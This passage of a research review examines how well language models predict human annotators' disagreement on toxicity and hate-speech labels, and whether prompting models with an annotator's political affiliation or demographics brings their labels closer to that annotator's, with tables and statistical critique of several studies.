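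For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 random texts and 200 highly divided ones, on which between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. They prompted the models to estimate what percentage of annotators would choose a label. The table shows the paper's results for prompts without worked examples, averaged over the five datasets.

| | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
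|---|---|---|---|
| Error on random texts | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Error on highly divided texts | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with human disagreement, random texts | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped chat models, especially on highly divided texts. Reasoning models were slightly more accurate on random texts, but on the divided ones they did worse than step-by-step chat models in all five datasets. This was also true when the prompt included worked examples. Compared with chat models that answered immediately, reasoning models had lower error on the divided texts in four of the five datasets without worked examples, but higher error in four of the five with them. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely had a significant effect.

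None of these methods predicted the divided texts well. The minority was always between a third and half of the annotators, so a model that answered "50%" every time would have missed by at most 0.17. All three methods missed by more than that on average. A constant answer couldn't distinguish divided texts from undisputed ones, but the comparison shows how often the models predicted agreement that didn't exist.

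Whether reasoning helps also depends on what the model is asked to predict. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label and sampled ten answers, reasoning models predicted the majority label better than chat models in 62.5% of comparisons. Reasoning models' training rewards a single correct answer, which fits that task better than estimating how many people disagree. In the few examples that the researchers read closely, the models' reasoning was mostly based on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

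### Learning the division from human labels

Human labels from the same task can help a model predict disagreement. DeBERTa, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of labelled texts, had a correlation of 0.55 with human disagreement about hate speech, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. But on the highly divided posts, the best large model had a smaller error, 0.17 compared with DeBERTa's 0.26.

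The systems in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition could also learn from labelled examples. The table compares the best entry for each dataset with a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better, but scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan distance | 0.422 | 0.518 |
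| Sarcasm, six-point scale | Earth mover's distance | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Paraphrase, eleven-point scale | Earth mover's distance | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Logical inference | Version of Manhattan distance for multiple labels | 0.233 | 0.595 |

Manhattan distance counts an error on a yes-or-no question twice, so the best irony entry was off by about 21 percentage points and the baseline by 26. The improvements were much smaller for irony, which had hundreds of annotators, than for paraphrase and inference, where the same four people labelled the whole dataset and explained their answers. Political labelling projects that recruit large crowds are more like the irony task and could expect similarly modest improvements.

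Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested whether using more computation when the model answers improves its estimates of human disagreement. Averaging several predictions or taking a majority vote improved the results consistently. Generating several answers and selecting the best one did not, although this method works well in mathematics, where answers can be checked. It is much less clear how to judge which estimate of human disagreement is better.

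Lu and colleagues trained models to produce a label, an explanation and a confidence score. The reward was higher when the confidence was closer to the share of annotators who chose that label, and it also depended on whether the explanation identified reasons for disagreement. On posts that five people had each rated as offensive or not, this training reduced Qwen3-8B's average error from 0.269 to 0.160. Training that rewarded only the correct majority label reduced it to 0.202.

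The new method also predicted the majority label slightly better than accuracy-only training did (83.6% correct compared with 83.1%), so a model can learn to describe the minority without getting worse at finding the majority. This skill transferred only partly between tasks. A model trained on sarcasm had an error of 0.228 on offensiveness, so a researcher would still want some labels from the task at hand.

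### The problem of small references

All these comparisons treat the annotators' answers as the true division of opinion, but most texts have only about four to six annotators. If 60% of a population would call a post toxic, the share who call it toxic in a random sample of n people has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). The table shows the effect on a model that predicts exactly 60%.

| Annotators | Standard error of the human share | Average error of the perfect prediction |
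|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 29 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 4 points |

With five annotators, the majority would choose the less popular answer 32% of the time. Some of the 21-point error on irony and the 16-point error on offensiveness must therefore come from having so few annotators, and a better model could not remove that part.

Small samples also make people look less divided than they are. Gini impurity, which Nakamura and colleagues used to measure how divided models were, averages (n − 1)/n of its true value in a sample of n people. That is 80% for five annotators and 50% for two. Adding more texts doesn't correct this, so a model that predicts the division accurately can appear too uncertain. Multiplying the sample value by n/(n − 1) removes the bias.

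Splitting the annotators by party leaves fewer labels in each group, which makes comparisons less reliable. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans would call a post toxic, and two randomly chosen people from each party label it. More Democrats than Republicans will call it toxic only 47% of the time. Otherwise, the parties will tie or the gap will be reversed. Unequal group sizes can also distort these comparisons. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models' similarity to White annotators and to Black annotators differed less when they compared equal numbers from each group.

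Estimating how divided each party is on a single post takes many more people. Even if 50 conservatives labelled the post, as could happen with the heavily annotated reference comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and 60% of them chose the same label, the standard error of that share would be about 7 percentage points.

With fewer annotators, a researcher can still compare models over many texts, but absolute error can rank them wrongly. Suppose one Republican labels each post, as in the data of Pofcher and colleagues, and 60% of Republicans would call each post toxic. A model that always predicts 60% has an average absolute error of 0.48, while an overconfident model that always predicts 100% has a lower error of 0.40. Squared error ranks them correctly, at 0.24 for the accurate model and 0.40 for the overconfident one, because noise in the labels adds the same amount to both scores.

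## Does telling the model the annotator's politics improve the match?

Adding an annotator's politics to the prompt does not reliably bring a model's labels closer to that annotator's. Two studies tested this with real annotators' labels and self-reported politics, using five small models on each of three tasks and giving the models no other details about the annotator. Agreement rose in four of the 15 comparisons, two of them with statistical significance, and fell in ten. Neither study concentrated on posts that divide the parties, where affiliation prompting could help most.

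### Early tests of demographic prompting

In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), Beck, Schuff and colleagues ran the broadest early test, with 17 models and seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Their prompts gave an annotator's gender, race, age range, education and political affiliation together. Only two of the datasets included the real annotators' attributes. For the other five, the researchers used attributes from the annotators of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, so a better score on those five can't show that the model captured the view of the person who chose the label.

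On the two datasets with real attributes, the two best models matched individual labels slightly more often when the prompt included the annotator's attributes. For toxicity, InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, went from 43% to 44%, and Meta's OPT-IML went from 42% to 45%. For sentiment, the gains were three and four percentage points. These figures don't show the effect of politics alone, because the prompts named all five attributes at once.

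The wording of the prompt mattered more than the annotator attributes did. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the same attributes changed 10% of InstructGPT's toxicity labels, and dropping the instruction changed 40%. Beck and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how many labels a model changed in response to the attributes and how much its accuracy improved.

Telling a model an annotator's attributes can help only to the extent that those attributes predict the annotator's answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated this limit for questions from an American political survey. Respondents' attributes could explain 61% of the variation in how much they blamed the president for a poor economy, and 24% of the variation in whether they thought same-sex couples should be able to adopt. Labels can be much harder to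 predict. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that annotators' demographics explained about 8% of the variation in whether they called tweets sexist. Those demographics did not include politics.

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on judging politeness and offensiveness. Naming demographic attributes in the prompt rarely helped, and the models' judgments were closest to those of White annotators. The study could not test politics either, because its dataset, POPQUORN, does not record annotators' politics.

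### Politics alone in five small models

Earlier studies had mostly compared a prompt without attributes to one with a single attribute or the full profile. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of attributes on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Two of their five datasets record the annotators' politics. One is the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. The other contains sentiment labels from people aged 50 or over, for sentences such as those older bloggers wrote about being old.

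The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa between each model and the annotators. A dagger marks a significant change from the prompt without attributes.

| Model | Toxicity, no attributes | Toxicity, politics only | Sentiment, no attributes | Sentiment, politics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.234 | 0.388 | 0.300 † |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.299 † | 0.419 | 0.396 † |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.251 † | 0.347 | 0.303 † |
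| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.192 † | 0.337 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.100 | 0.059 † | 0.265 | 0.239 † |
| Average | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.351 | 0.312 |

Telling the model the annotator's politics raised agreement on toxicity for Qwen and Mistral and lowered it for Llama and DeepSeek, with no net change overall. On sentiment, agreement fell for every model. Politics also produced the lowest kappa of the nine single attributes for every model except Qwen.

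Affiliation prompting had little room to improve the match in either dataset. Liberals and conservatives in the toxicity data flagged comments at almost the same rate overall, and there is no obvious reason for them to disagree about the tone of sentences on ageing. The results are good evidence that telling the model an annotator's politics can worsen the match when politics is barely relevant, but weak evidence about its effect on posts about race, immigration or abortion.

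The sentiment result also depends on the measure. When the prompt named the annotator's politics, the share of labels matched exactly rose by one to three percentage points for all five models. Average accuracy across the five possible answers, counting each answer equally, fell for four models and stayed the same for Qwen. The most likely explanation is that the models labeled more sentences "neutral". About 43% of the human labels were "neutral", so more "neutral" answers would produce more exact matches while making the models worse at telling positive sentences from negative ones.

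### Combining politics with other attributes

Mistral matched annotators on toxicity more closely than any other model, with its kappa rising from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. LGBTQ status alone raised it to 0.316, so adding politics increased it by only 0.007. The other three models that improved did best without politics: Gemma with religion, Llama with LGBTQ status and race, and Qwen with age, LGBTQ status and religion. Qwen's kappa rose from 0.157 to 0.288 when the prompt gave politics, gender, LGBTQ status and religion, but its best prompt reached 0.294. DeepSeek did best with no attributes.

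Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three informative attributes work best and that the full profile includes too many. The full profile was never the best prompt for any model on any task. However, there is only one way to use all eight toxicity attributes, compared with 28 ways to use two and 56 ways to use three, so the best result from two or three attributes would tend to be higher than the full profile's even if every combination were equally good. There are 70 combinations of four, more than of any other size, and none was ever the best prompt on toxicity, which does suggest that shorter profiles work better.

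The full profile also did less harm than the paper's text suggests. In the detailed results on toxicity, only DeepSeek declined significantly, although the text describes a significant decline for most models. Qwen improved significantly with the full profile, from 0.157 to 0.240.

The three tasks without political data were similarly uneven:

- **Politeness:** Gemma improved with every single attribute, most of all with occupation (from 0.372 to 0.411). The other four models did best with none.
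- **Offensiveness:** Race raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256. Mistral's best combination reached 0.246, which is an improvement on one of the two baselines the paper gives (0.243) but not on the other (0.284).
- **Emotion:** Age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 61%, while naming the person's country cut Gemma's from 73% to 47%.

### Could the best result be luck?

Eight attributes can form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared each one with the baseline by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the difference on many random resamples of the data. They called a change significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If no combination had a real effect, about 2.5% of them, or roughly six per model, would still show a significant gain. The paper describes no correction for these chance findings and no separate data for checking the winning combination.

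The published results allow a rough estimate of how large a gain chance alone could produce. For Mistral, a change of 0.013 was not significant and one of 0.023 was, so the standard error of a change is probably between 0.007 and 0.012. If none of the 255 combinations had any real effect and their results were independent, the best would still beat the baseline by about 2.8 standard errors on average, or 0.02 to 0.03. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would require a gain of 3.7 standard errors, which is at most about 0.044.

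Mistral's gain of 0.047 passes this strict test, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. Llama's best gain of 0.024 is about what chance would produce. The evidence for gains on sentiment is weaker still. Nine attributes form 511 combinations, so for each model about 13 would appear significantly better than the baseline by chance. Yet only one of Qwen's five best combinations and one of DeepSeek's were significantly better. Mistral's additional gain of 0.007 from adding politics to LGBTQ status is within the margin of error.

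Even a real gain over the baseline may not come from the attribute. The baseline prompt asks the model to rate the text, while the other prompts ask how a certain person would rate it, and that change alone could affect the answers. About 82% of the toxicity annotators were heterosexual, so most of the prompts with LGBTQ status gave the same information. Yet Qwen's share of exact matches rose from 21% to 39% with those prompts. About 52% of the human labels were "not at all toxic", so a prompt that made the model's ratings less severe could have produced much of that rise.

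Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* by testing prompts with placebo attributes, whose values they drew at random, alongside prompts with the annotator's attributes and prompts with none. For politics, an even closer control would shuffle the affiliations, so that some prompts describe a conservative annotator as liberal. If the shuffled prompts worked as well as the correct ones, the gain would not come from knowing the annotator's politics.

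### Learnability and directional coherence

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also looked for properties of the human labels that predict which attributes are worth naming. The size of an attribute's influence on the labels did not predict this for any model or task. They then tried two other measures.

Learnability is how well a simple classifier predicts the labels when it can give each word a different weight for each group. For example, it might learn that a certain slur raises liberals' toxicity ratings more than conservatives'. The researchers trained one classifier per attribute on 80% of the data and measured each one's kappa on the rest. On toxicity, political affiliation scored 0.161, the second lowest of eight attributes, and education scored highest at 0.201. On sentiment, political affiliation also scored 0.161, the lowest of nine. These scores include what the classifier learned from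 the words alone, so they don't show how much politics added.

Directional coherence is how similarly the groups treat the same words. The researchers took the 200 words with the strongest weights for any group and ranked them separately for each group. They then calculated the rank correlation ρ for every pair of groups and averaged the results on a scale that suits correlations:

coherence = tanh(average of arctanh(ρ))

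A coherence near 1 means that words that signal toxicity for one group also do so for the others, and a negative value means that the groups treat them in opposite ways. Politics had a coherence of 0.002 on toxicity, which is effectively zero. This is an average, and some groups differed clearly, such as independents and liberals, whose correlation was −0.40. On sentiment, politics had a coherence of 0.037.

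The researchers argue that prompting works best when an attribute is both learnable and coherent, because no single persona can match groups with opposite reactions. But each prompt names only one group. If liberals find a word toxic and conservatives find it harmless, coherence is low, yet knowing the annotator's politics should help most in this case. It wouldn't help if both groups reacted alike, even though coherence would then be high.

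The toxicity results don't support the theory well either. Race had the highest coherence (0.250), but naming it alone did not significantly improve any model. Religion had a coherence of almost zero but produced the highest average kappa of any single attribute (0.228). LGBTQ status, which was both learnable and coherent, does fit the theory. Politics came third on average, despite scoring low on both measures. A researcher can't use either measure to decide in advance whether to include politics, and still has to test it on some labelled posts.

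A larger change in a model's internal activity also did not mean that it predicted annotators' labels better. The researchers recorded the ten most active neurons in each layer and checked how many were different when the prompt named an attribute. On sentiment, naming the annotator's politics changed 29% of Gemma's most active neurons, more than any other attribute did, but it also caused Gemma's largest drop in agreement. DeepSeek's most active neurons changed more than any other model's, yet no single attribute significantly improved its agreement on any of the four tasks scored with kappa.

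### Conservative and liberal annotators of offensive posts

The larger study by Sap and colleagues is a more relevant test because its conservative annotators gave posts in African American English higher offensiveness ratings than its liberal annotators did. Draetta and colleagues used these ratings to test five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, dropped those exactly in the middle of the scale, and kept 3,094 labels from 176 annotators. Each prompt told the model to adopt an identity, such as a white woman with a conservative leaning, and showed it four labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two labels.

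| Model | No attributes | Politics only | Race and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.522 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.492 | 0.435 | 0.428 |

The paper gives two baselines for DeepSeek, 0.492 and 0.584. The table uses 0.492 because it matches the scores for the separate labels.

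Telling the models only the annotator's politics improved the score for Gemma alone, and by just 0.010. Llama had the best result overall when told both race and politics, but politics again added almost nothing. The paper lists a score of 0.689 for race alone, which must be a misprint, because the precision and recall beside it give about 0.786.

Llama's gain of 0.009 had a p-value of 0.018, just above the significance threshold of 0.017 that Draetta and colleagues used after correcting for three tests. The correction should have been stricter, because they had picked the best of seven combinations for each model. The prompts barely affected Llama, which gave the same label as the baseline 97.5% of the time when the prompt included all three attributes.

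Adding the annotator's race and politics to the prompt changed 120 of about 3,070 labels compared with the baseline. It corrected 72 and made 48 wrong, a net gain of 24. Of the 120 changes, 95 were from "offensive" to "not offensive". Without these attributes, Llama called too many posts offensive, so becoming more lenient improved its score. Llama could have become more lenient without learning anything about how liberals and conservatives differ.

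Leniency also caused some clear mistakes. One post called America "trash" because of "too many immigrants", and all its annotators found it offensive. The baseline also labelled it offensive, describing it as xenophobic. With race and politics in the prompt, Llama labelled it "not offensive" and explained that it was a political statement. Prompting a model to take a political perspective may make it more likely to treat hostility as opinion, though Draetta and colleagues found only a handful of such cases.

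### Which groups the prompt helps

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some annotators and losses for others. Occhipinti and colleagues looked for such differences in 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails and the intimacy of tweets. The human ratings came from 971 annotators. The prompts named one or two of four attributes (gender, age, race and education) but not politics, so anything the results suggest about affiliation prompting is an inference.

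The researchers compared the model's probabilities with each group's label distribution, using the similarity score based on earth mover's distance. They measured the effect of a prompt as follows:

effect = similarity with the group named − similarity with no group named

For example, on the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, telling the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge as a man raised its similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Telling it to judge as a woman raised its similarity to the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67, because it then gave a probability of 0.84 to "not offensive at all", a rating only two of the four women had chosen.

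Before any prompting, every model was closest to White and college-educated annotators. On average, similarity to White annotators was higher than to Black annotators by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, while the gap between men and women was below 0.01. Base models generally matched the oldest annotators best, and most instruction-tuned models matched the youngest best.

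Naming the group helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. Averaged over the three tasks, the instruction-tuned models moved closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree. They moved away from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss, 0.033, was for Black annotators. Group size alone does not explain this pattern, because women were not a small minority in these data.

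The losses were concentrated in offensiveness, where naming the group reduced similarity by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women. Naming two attributes could reduce similarity further. For Black women it fell by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared each group's real difference from the average annotator with the change that naming the group caused in the models' ratings. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' results for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

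| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators by about half and produced one for women that was absent from the human ratings. On politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but the models gave higher ratings when told the annotator was Asian.

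A change in the right direction can still make the match worse if the model's ratings were already too high. Suppose the average annotator rates a set of comments at 0.30, Black annotators rate it at 0.35, and the model rates it at 0.40. If the prompt raises the model's rating by 0.08, to 0.48, its error for Black annotators grows from 0.05 to 0.13. On offensiveness, the more a prompt raised a model's ratings, the more their similarity to annotators' ratings fell (correlation −0.93).

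The models initially rated politeness far too low, at 0.38 compared with the annotators' 0.58. Most prompts raised the ratings and so improved the match, but only five of the 11 profiles, which included combinations such as Black women, moved the ratings in the direction that group actually differed. As with Llama's labels in the previous study, much of the benefit came from correcting a general error, which a researcher could do more directly by adjusting the model's overall severity to match a sample of human labels.

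Instruction tuning is a plausible cause of the uneven effects, because naming a group improved the match for the base versions of the same models across every gender, race and education group. However, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the instruction-tuned models received prompts in a chat format and the base models in plain text. The base models also had more room to improve, since they matched annotators less well to begin with.

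The same method would work well for politics. Researchers could measure how far conservatives' ratings of each type of post differ from the average, then check whether including the word "conservative" in the prompt shifts a model's ratings by the same amount. A separate question is whether models given partisan personas exaggerate party differences as they exaggerated racial ones.

### Larger models and trained models

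Larger models have not shown a clear advantage at using this information. Among the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, size correlated strongly (0.85) with how well a model matched annotators when it was given no attributes. Across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much naming a group helped. In a study of sexism labels that included GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, Mohammadi and colleagues found that personas often failed to help and sometimes made the labels worse.

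In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) report that demographic personas improved three models' classification of hate speech. But the personas did not match real people with the same attributes, and different personas largely agreed with each other. This kind of improvement is useful for building a better general classifier, but not for learning how a particular group reads a post.

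All these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may know more about how conservatives and liberals read particular posts. The results on size are a reason not to assume this, but they only cover models up to 70 billion parameters and don't address politics.

Personal attributes can be more useful when a model learns what they mean from human labels, as Zhang and Çöltekin's networks did. Even a simple version that attached the attributes to the text predicted individual labels better than networks with a separate layer for each annotator and no attributes. A trained network can learn that conservatives are stricter about one kind of post and more lenient about another, whereas a prompted model has to rely on what it already associates with the word "conservative".

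Zhang and Çöltekin also report that political groups were more than twice as far apart as random groups in the network's learned representation of annotators. This is only weak evidence that politics contributed to the gain, because the network received each annotator's ideology as an input and would separate liberals from conservatives to some extent even if both groups gave identical labels.

Other datasets could also be used for direct tests. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists an Indonesian hate speech dataset that records annotators' presidential votes and an English moral sentiment dataset that records their ideology and moral values. The LGBTQ+ comments from Pofcher and colleagues would be especially suitable because Democrats and Republicans labelled the same comments and often disagreed. Gains may also differ when the model predicts a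 group's average label instead of one person's.

The table summarizes the prompting studies that compared models with real annotators.

| Study | Attributes in the prompt | Models | Target | Change from the prompt without attributes | Politics tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Gender, race, age, education and politics together | Two best of 17 | Individual toxicity and sentiment labels | Accuracy up 1 to 4 points | Only with other attributes |
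| Sun and colleagues | Demographic attributes | Nine | Politeness and offensiveness ratings | Rarely improved | No |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Politics | Five, 3B to 12B | Individual toxicity labels | Average kappa from 0.208 to 0.207 | Yes, alone |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Politics | Five, 3B to 12B | Individual sentiment labels | Average kappa from 0.351 to 0.312 | Yes, alone |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | LGBTQ status and politics | Mistral 7B | Individual toxicity labels | Kappa from 0.276 to 0.323, of which politics added 0.007 | With one other attribute |
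| Draetta and colleagues | Politics | Five, 7B to 8B | Individual offensiveness labels | F1 between 0.063 lower and 0.010 higher | Yes, alone |
| Draetta and colleagues | Race and politics | Llama 3.1 8B | Individual offensiveness labels | F1 from 0.779 to 0.788 | With one other attribute |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | One or two of gender, age, race and education | 23, 4B to 70B | Groups' label distributions | Better for 10 of 11 base models and 5 of 12 instruction-tuned models | No |
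| Mohammadi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region | Four, including GPT-4o | Sexism labels | Often no gain, sometimes worse | No |

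## What does a partisan persona change in the model's labels?

A partisan persona can change which posts a model flags while leaving its overall accuracy almost the same. The larger models flag more attacks on the persona's own side, whether left or right. Real partisans may do the same, but studies that compare personas with people find that models often get the size of group differences wrong, and sometimes the direction.

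### How 400 extreme personas labelled the same posts

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* started with 200,000 short character descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic personas. Six open models, three of which also read images, answered the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and it gives an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 personas that best combined extreme and consistent scores in each of the four corners formed by these two scales. Each text model then took on each of its 400 personas to label the same 10,000 texts.

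Many of the descriptions barely mention politics. The libertarian-left examples include a socialist who argues against free trade, but also a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. A persona's position is based on how one model answered the questionnaire in that role, so prompting a model with these personas differs from prompting it with an affiliation.

Averaged over all 400 personas, accuracy hardly moved. It went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% with one for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. The share of texts labelled hateful varied more:

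| Model | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |

A partisan persona can change how many texts a model flags with little effect on accuracy, because the extra correct and incorrect flags partly cancel out. Llama-3.1-70B flagged about 520 more of the 10,000 texts with a libertarian-left persona than with an authoritarian-right one. The published precision figures imply that about 210 of the extra flags were correct and 310 were wrong, so accuracy was only one percentage point lower with the libertarian-left persona.

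The paper concludes that left-leaning personas label content as harmful more readily. Qwen's results only partly support this, because its authoritarian-left personas flagged the fewest texts. The prompt also told models to reflect the persona's "sensitivity level to hateful content", which encourages them to adjust their threshold. The human annotators in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* showed a weak trend in the opposite direction from the personas.

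### Attacks on political groups

The second test used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which the dataset's annotators had labelled hateful. The researchers chose a new set of personas for each model, 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far right. The table shows the share of posts each side flagged.

| Model | Attacks on Democrats: left personas | Right personas | Attacks on Republicans: left personas | Right personas |
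|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.8% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.9% | 49.0% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

In the smallest model, left personas flagged more whoever the target was. In the two larger models, each side flagged more of the attacks on its own side. The paper expresses these differences as odds ratios. For attacks on Republicans, Llama-3.1-70B gives:

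odds for left personas = 0.555 / 0.445 ≈ 1.25

odds for right personas = 0.680 / 0.320 ≈ 2.13

odds ratio = 1.25 / 2.13 ≈ 0.59

A ratio below 1 means left personas flagged these posts less readily. For attacks on Democrats, the ratio is 1.92. Dividing 1.92 by 0.59 gives about 3.3 and removes the effect of each side's general strictness, much like the subtraction Sachdeva and colleagues used for human annotators. The same calculation gives 1.6 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B mostly changed its threshold for flagging posts, while the two larger models also reacted to the target. Size is a plausible reason for the difference, since the two Llama models belong to the same family, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

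The paper describes the larger models' personas as defending their own side and playing down attacks on the other. The rates can't distinguish these two effects, because they compare left personas only with right ones, not with the model's labels without a persona. Since every post was hateful, the test also can't show whether a right-wing persona would flag ordinary criticism of Republicans.

The more important limit is that the researchers did not compare the personas' labels with those of real liberals and conservatives, so the study does not show how closely they match. Ideology also affected how Sachdeva and colleagues' human annotators reacted to political targets, so some difference between the personas' labels is realistic, but it could still be far too large or too small.

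### Why an earlier study of memes found almost nothing

Three of the same researchers had earlier concluded that a persona's politics hardly affects the model's labels. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had one 8-billion-parameter vision model judge 1,000 memes as 60 personas. Agreement was nearly the same between personas from the same corner of the political chart (a kappa of 0.863) as between personas from different corners (0.851).

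Explicitly stating the persona's ideology made little difference to how the memes were labeled. On a set of tweets with images, though, agreement was 0.859 among explicitly right-wing personas and 0.849 among left-wing ones, compared with 0.807 between the two groups.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The later one tested the same vision model on memes and again found a tiny gap, 0.863 within corners and 0.843 between them, but reported it as highly significant. Its 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, compared with 1,770 for the earlier study's 60. Each persona appears in hundreds of those pairs, so the significance test overstates the evidence.

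The larger effects came from material and models that the first study did not include:

| Model and material | Kappa within corners | Kappa between corners |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general hate speech | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, general hate speech | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacks on political groups | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, attacks on political groups | 0.583 | 0.414 |

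Even the small model's labels divided along political lines when the posts were about politics. An average over general hate speech, or over memes about race and religion, can therefore miss most of a partisan persona's effect.

### Political personas and the labels they produce

Other models' labels also change more with a persona's politics than with most other attributes. Yang and colleagues gave three models personas defined by a single trait and had them label 500 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. In Mistral-Medium, agreement (alpha) was 0.57 among the political personas and at least 0.83 among personas that differed in age, race, religion, gender, education or loneliness. Political personas also had the lowest agreement in GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.81. In Qwen3-32B, political and education personas tied for the lowest agreement, at 0.52.

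The right-wing persona matched the human majority much better than the left-wing one in Mistral-Medium and GPT-OSS-120B. All three models labelled posts too harshly, and the right-wing persona was less harsh, so its better match is probably another case of a persona correcting a general error. The result is not evidence about conservatives, because the dataset does not record its annotators' politics.

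One post in the data was "amazing how white south africans still manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes". With a left-wing persona, GPT-OSS-120B labelled it "offensive", reasoning that the left is probably sensitive to racism and stereotyping. With a right-wing persona, it labelled the post "normal", reasoning that it might be teasing. The human label was "hate speech". The model seems to have treated the left as quick to take offence in general, because a persona that was protective only of the groups the left usually defends would have had little reason to be stricter about a joke at white people's expense.

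Personas can also reproduce differences that depend on the kind of post. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) compared Black and conservative personas on posts like those Sap and colleagues used. Among the posts where the two differed most, conservative personas rated openly racist posts as less toxic than Black personas did, and posts in African American English as more toxic. Human conservatives show a similar pattern, but the comparison mixes race with politics, and these posts may not be typical.

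### Headline ratings by people and partisan personas

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compares models directly with real partisans. In the experiment, 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Three models then rated the same headlines, each time given a description of one participant that included their politics and, where available, traits such as age and education.

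People rated neutral headlines highest, and rated headlines that favoured their own side about half a point above those that favoured the other. The models reproduced this gap to very different degrees:

| Rater | Own side, compared with neutral | Other side, compared with neutral | Gap | Share of the human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.70 | −1.20 | 0.50 | |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.97 | −1.40 | 0.43 | 86% |
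| Gemma 2 9B | −0.63 | −0.81 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.01 | about 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 came close, although the paper gives no margin of error for the 86%. This result is encouraging for stronger models, but it concerns how partisans judge the accuracy of headlines and may not carry over to hate speech.

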